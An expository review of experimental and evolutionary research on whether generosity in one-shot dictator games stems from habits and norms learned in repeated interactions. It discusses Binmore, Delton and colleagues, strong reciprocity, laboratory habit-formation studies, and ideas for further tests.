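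### Fairness as a convention from everyday life

Under the folk theorem, patient players can settle on almost any division, so they need some way to choose one. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, argues that fairness norms evolved for this purpose. He treats everyday life as a repeated game with many equilibria, in which a shared idea of fairness lets people settle on one without negotiating. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, he thinks people judge fairness by what they would have agreed to if their positions were going to be reassigned at random afterwards. Such a norm can help a poor party only as long as the rich party would not do better by walking away.

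Binmore argues in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) that people playing a game for the first time follow the norm of whatever familiar situation the experimenter's presentation brings to mind, rather than working out the game's equilibria. He cites a public-good game that the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran with the Orma, an East African people. Her assistants immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the collections that villages hold to build schools. Villagers strictly enforce the real collections, although nobody in the experiment could punish a player who contributed nothing. Ensminger suggested that the harambee custom may have prompted the players' generous contributions.

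If fairness in one-shot games is learned in repeated ones, a norm should fade with practice in games where following it is not an equilibrium. Somewhat more than half of participants cooperate in their first prisoner's dilemma, but two surveys of public-good experiments that Binmore cites found that about 90% of participants end up contributing nothing. A habit of offering half can survive in the ultimatum game because any division can be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in the dictator game is to keep everything, so gifts should shrink with practice, as they did in Magdeburg.

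Binmore does not expect gifts to disappear. He thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, because human ancestors lived in groups where almost everyone was related. His account is hard to test with dictator games alone because he does not specify how large a gift can be and still count as a small sacrifice.

### Generosity as the safer mistake

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, start from the fact that nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again. Mistaking a single meeting for the start of a relationship wastes one favour, while the opposite mistake may lose many rounds of cooperation.

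Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 coin and gives the partner 3. The partner cooperates at first and then copies whatever the player did in the previous round. A player who always cooperates or always defects would earn the following amounts.

| Player's strategy | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 coins | 10 coins |
| Always defect | 3 coins | 3 coins |

Cooperating loses 1 coin if there is only one round but gains 7 if there are five. It therefore pays on average if the chance of five rounds is more than one in eight, which means it can pay even when a single round is much more likely.

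Delton and colleagues simulated this problem with populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Half of the pairs met once and half met repeatedly. Each agent saw an imperfect clue about whether its pair would meet again, and agents that earned more left more offspring. In the first generation, agents almost never cooperated when they judged that they would probably meet only once.

In one set of simulations, agents who judged an interaction to be one-shot were wrong only 16% of the time, but they still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the interactions they judged this way when repeated interactions lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% when they lasted ten. With better clues, agents were wrong in only 7% of these judgements, and they still cooperated in 47% of these cases when repeated interactions averaged ten rounds.

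The result depends on how much a player loses by starting selfishly. Agents in the main simulations either followed the copying strategy or defected in every round. A more flexible player could defect in the first round and cooperate in any later ones. Against the partner in the example, this would earn 3 coins in a single round and 8 over five rounds. Always cooperating would earn only 2 coins more over five rounds, so it would be the better choice only if the chance of five rounds was more than one in three. At 16%, the selfish start would be better. Delton and colleagues also tested agents who never forgave a defection, and generosity still evolved. The strength of their explanation therefore depends partly on how easily real people forgive a selfish start.

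Whether cooperating is worthwhile also depends on what the partner can offer. If the partner in the example could return only 1.5 coins a round, cooperating would gain 1 coin over five rounds and lose 1 in a single round, so five rounds would have to be at least as likely as one. On this reasoning, people should be less generous to someone who will always be poor. But dictators give more to recipients they consider deserving, so the model alone doesn't explain gifts to people in need. Perhaps need was often temporary in the past, so helping someone through a bad season was a good investment.

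### The case for a real preference

Fehr and Henrich (2003) disagree with the view that one-shot generosity is left over from repeated interactions. They use the term strong reciprocity for people's willingness to repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous one-shot encounters with unrelated strangers. They think people can tell such encounters from lasting relationships and still act this way because they care about fairness. In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, they argue that theories based on kinship, repeated favours or reputation can explain this behaviour only as a maladaptation, a tendency that works badly where it appears. Other researchers have proposed that generosity spread because groups with cooperative members or customs did better than others.

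The earlier experiments showed that people give less when they have no future dealings to protect, so they notice, at least to some extent, when a game is one-shot. This is consistent with Delton and colleagues' explanation, because their agents also cooperate more when a relationship seems likely to last. These agents can still be generous when they correctly judge that a meeting is probably the only one.

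The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Evolution could have given people a liking for generosity because generosity usually benefited the giver in lasting relationships. A dictator with that liking would not be confused or hoping for repayment. The clearer disagreement is with Binmore, who expects much of the generosity in experiments to disappear once people have learned how the game works.

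Evidence on how people behave across situations does not settle whether fairness in one-shot games is learned in repeated ones. *Do the right thing* (2018) cites several studies in which people who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others, including games played later. This fits a stable preference, but a habit formed over many years would also be stable. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) points out that tiny changes in the setting can greatly alter how much people give. That is hard to explain if people care only about how the money ends up divided, and easier to explain if the setting reminds them of a norm.

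Binmore also disputes one of the best-known experiments on Fehr's side, in which employers offered high wages and workers could respond with extra effort. Workers often did, although employers could not punish those who didn't. But in 16 of the 26 final rounds where a worker could have reciprocated, the worker made the smallest possible effort. Most workers therefore seem to have been thinking of later rounds, though a sizeable minority made extra effort even in the final round.

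The employers and workers were anonymous, so no worker could build a personal reputation. Binmore shows why they might still cooperate, using a model in which eight employers and nine workers each have a one in eight chance of being a committed reciprocator, who cooperates until someone else does not. Even selfish workers then have a reason to respond to high wages with effort until the last round, because one betrayal could lead others in the market to stop cooperating and end the high wages for everyone. An experiment with changing partners in a small group may therefore keep some of the effects of a repeated game.

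### Giving people new habits in the laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether repeated games shape generosity by randomly assigning 96 participants at Harvard to different repeated games and then measuring what they gave in one-shot games. Everyone first played about 50 rounds of prisoner's dilemmas. For some, each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted eight rounds on average and cooperation could be profitable. For others, the chance was only 1/8 and the reward for betraying a cooperative partner was slightly higher, so cooperation was never an equilibrium.

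All participants then played several one-shot games, including a dictator game over 100 units of laboratory money. Those who had played the long matches gave 22.7% on average, while those who had played the short ones gave 9.5%. First-stage earnings do not explain this difference, because Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting payments and the more generous group had slightly less money when it began the dictator game.

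People who had met many cooperative partners might also have assumed that the recipient was kind and deserved a gift. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. Dictators gave 27.4% after long matches and 16.5% after short ones. This makes it less likely that beliefs about the recipient caused the difference.

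Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a rule of thumb and then apply it where it does not. To test this, they gave the Harvard participants three puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. The earlier matches had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. People who stop to think may be better at recognising that the dictator game is different.

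The experiment had no group that went straight to the dictator game, so it does not show whether long matches raised giving or short ones lowered it. The second seems more likely, because Peysakhovich and Rand expect people in countries with strong institutions to arrive with cooperative habits, and even the more generous Harvard group gave less than the 28% average in Engel's meta-analysis. If so, the long matches added little to participants' existing generosity, and the short ones, which were mostly single encounters, removed much of it.

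### When the habits did not carry over

A later experiment at the Kellogg School of Management measured giving before and after the prisoner's dilemmas. Its 168 participants played 25 rounds of long matches and 25 rounds of short ones, in either order, with the same two continuation probabilities. They gave about 25% in the dictator game at the start. At the end, those who had just played long matches gave 19.0%, and those who had just played short ones gave 19.6%.

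The most recent games therefore made no difference to giving. This does not directly contradict the Harvard result, because everyone at Kellogg had played both kinds of match by the end. But 25 rounds in which cooperation could be profitable did not restore giving to its original level. The fall of almost 6 percentage points could be due to practice, which also lowered giving in experiments without any prisoner's dilemmas.

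At Kellogg, the share of participants who cooperated rose from 18% in the last round of short matches to 55% in the next round, when long matches began. Participants who moved from long to short matches adjusted more slowly. Their cooperation fell from 48% to 40% at first and then continued to decline. Participants who played short matches first started out cooperating about as often as those who had just finished the long ones. This fits Binmore's view that people arrive at a laboratory with expectations from lasting relationships, and the results also show how quickly those expectations can change.

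In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) found no sign that habits from repeated play carried over to giving. Their 278 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then divided $6 with someone who would take part in a later experiment. Across treatments, cooperating gave the partner 1.5 to 4 times what it cost. Participants cooperated more when the benefit was larger, but they did not give more afterwards.

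All of these matches had a 7/8 chance of continuing, whereas at Harvard the length of the relationship changed as well. The computer also reversed one in eight of the players' moves, so even a cooperative partner sometimes seemed selfish. Either feature could have made the treatments too similar to create different habits. The result still suggests that a modest change in the payoff from cooperation is not enough to alter what people give to strangers.

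Other evidence is also mixed. Peysakhovich and Rand cite an experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which people's behaviour in a one-shot trust game did not depend on whether they had earlier played with one partner or with strangers. In *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014) gave some participants money that came from another person's good deed. This did not significantly increase generosity or cooperation in four comparisons involving 572 people. But receiving one kindness is much weaker training than playing 50 rounds, so we can learn little about habits from this result.

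### Habits from rules and institutions

People may also learn to cooperate because an authority makes them. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public-good game in groups of three. In some groups, a central authority had a 5% to 20% chance of inspecting each player's contribution, and fined those who had contributed less than the maximum. Players in these groups contributed about 83% of their money, compared with 46% in groups without inspections.

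The players then divided money with someone new in a one-shot dictator game. Those from groups with inspections gave 32.4% on average, and the others gave 25.3%. The difference was larger when the dictator game came immediately after the public-good game (36.8% versus 25.2%). When participants first had a chance to punish a selfish stranger, the averages were 28.1% and 25.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

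This experiment supports the idea that experience in one game affects giving in another. It doesn't support the idea that people simply repeat what earned them money, because the fines were too small to make full contributions profitable for a selfish player, even with the highest chance of inspection. People may have learned from the rule what others expected of them. Both sets of groups played ten rounds, so the difference in giving came from the fines, not from repetition.

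Outside the laboratory, the connection is weaker. Stagnaro and colleagues asked 707 Americans how much confidence they had in the police and the courts. On a four-point scale, each additional point of confidence was associated with giving about 0.9 cents more out of 30. The relationship was similar in a second survey of 1,705 people, but in both surveys confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in gifts. People who are generous for other reasons may also be more likely to trust institutions.

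It is also unclear how long such habits last. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions to a public good did not immediately return to their usual level after rewards or punishments ended, and that rewards had a more lasting effect than punishments. But in other experiments that Peysakhovich and Rand describe, cooperation soon collapsed when it stopped being an equilibrium. They point out that everyday life keeps renewing people's habits, so a habit that fades within an hour in the laboratory might still matter outside it.

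### Generous people are not always better partners

Dreber and colleagues also compared each person's gift in the dictator game with how they had behaved in the prisoner's dilemmas. People who gave more cooperated more in the treatment where defecting was the only equilibrium, but the size of the gift did not predict cooperation where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The same pattern appeared in the Kellogg experiment with long and short matches, whether the dictator game came before or after the matches.

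When cooperation is in everyone's interest, selfish people have as much reason to cooperate as generous ones. Most participants in Dreber and colleagues' study said long-run earnings were a more important reason for cooperating than helping their partner or doing the right thing. A poor person with something valuable to offer may therefore do as well with a selfish rich partner as with a generous one. The partner's generosity matters more when the relationship is short or the poor person has little to offer.

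These results count against a simple version of the habit theory, in which the people who cooperate most in repeated games also give the most to strangers. They do not refute the broader idea. If everyone in a society has learned to cooperate in lasting relationships, the habit could raise everyone's gifts without explaining why some people give more than others.

We cannot treat a gift in a repeated game as a one-shot gift plus a fixed extra amount for the future. Someone who would give a stranger 30 coins and someone who would give nothing might both give 40 to a valued partner. Repetition would then add 10 coins to the first person's gift and 40 to the second's.

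### What the gap between the games leaves out

Suppose people give 28 coins out of 100 in a one-shot game and 40 in a repeated one. The measured gap is 12 coins. If 10 of the 28 coins come from habits formed in lasting relationships, repetition accounts for those 10 as well as the 12, or 22 of the 40 coins, and the measured gap understates its effect by almost half.

A poor person would gain 12 coins a round by choosing a lasting relationship with a rich stranger over a single meeting, since the stranger's habits are already formed in either case. The figure of 22 coins matters if we want to know what would happen in a society where hardly anyone met twice, because people there might never have learned to give the other 10.

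In the UCLA insurance experiment, rich winners gave about as large a share as one-shot dictators do. But if one-shot giving is itself a habit learned from repeated interactions in everyday life, both gifts could depend on repetition, and subtracting one from the other would hide most of repetition's effect.

The laboratory results give only a rough idea of how large the habit might be. Past experience changed one-shot giving by about 13 percentage points in the Harvard experiment, 11 in its online replication and 7 in the experiment with fines. The largest difference is not much smaller than the 16-point gap between average ultimatum and dictator offers, but the negative results make it risky to assume that habits account for a similar amount of ordinary giving. The short matches may also have made people less generous for another reason, such as annoyance at being betrayed so often.

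### How to test the idea further

A better experiment would measure giving before the repeated games, immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later. It would randomly assign people to long matches, short matches or an unrelated task. A different research team would run the later dictator games so that participants did not see them as part of the same study. If people assigned to long matches gave more than those assigned to the unrelated task, and some of the increase lasted, that would be strong evidence for learned habits. If only short matches had an effect and it disappeared within days, the Harvard result would look more like a temporary reaction to the laboratory.

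A more demanding test would use real relationships. An employer could randomly assign new workers to fixed crews or to crews that changed daily, with the same pay and tasks. After six months, researchers could ask the workers to divide money with strangers from another city. If members of fixed crews gave more, lasting relationships would have made them more generous to strangers. If both groups gave the same, six months of repeated dealings would not be enough to change adults' one-shot giving, although adults might have formed their habits in childhood.

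A test of Delton and colleagues' explanation should change the chance of another meeting without changing how close the dictator feels to the recipient. An experimenter could recruit recipients who were about to move and randomly tell each dictator whether the recipient was staying nearby or going abroad. Smaller gifts to recipients described as going abroad would suggest that part of an ordinary one-shot gift depends on the possibility of meeting again. Equal gifts would be harder to interpret, because people might have evolved to be generous even when another meeting is very unlikely.
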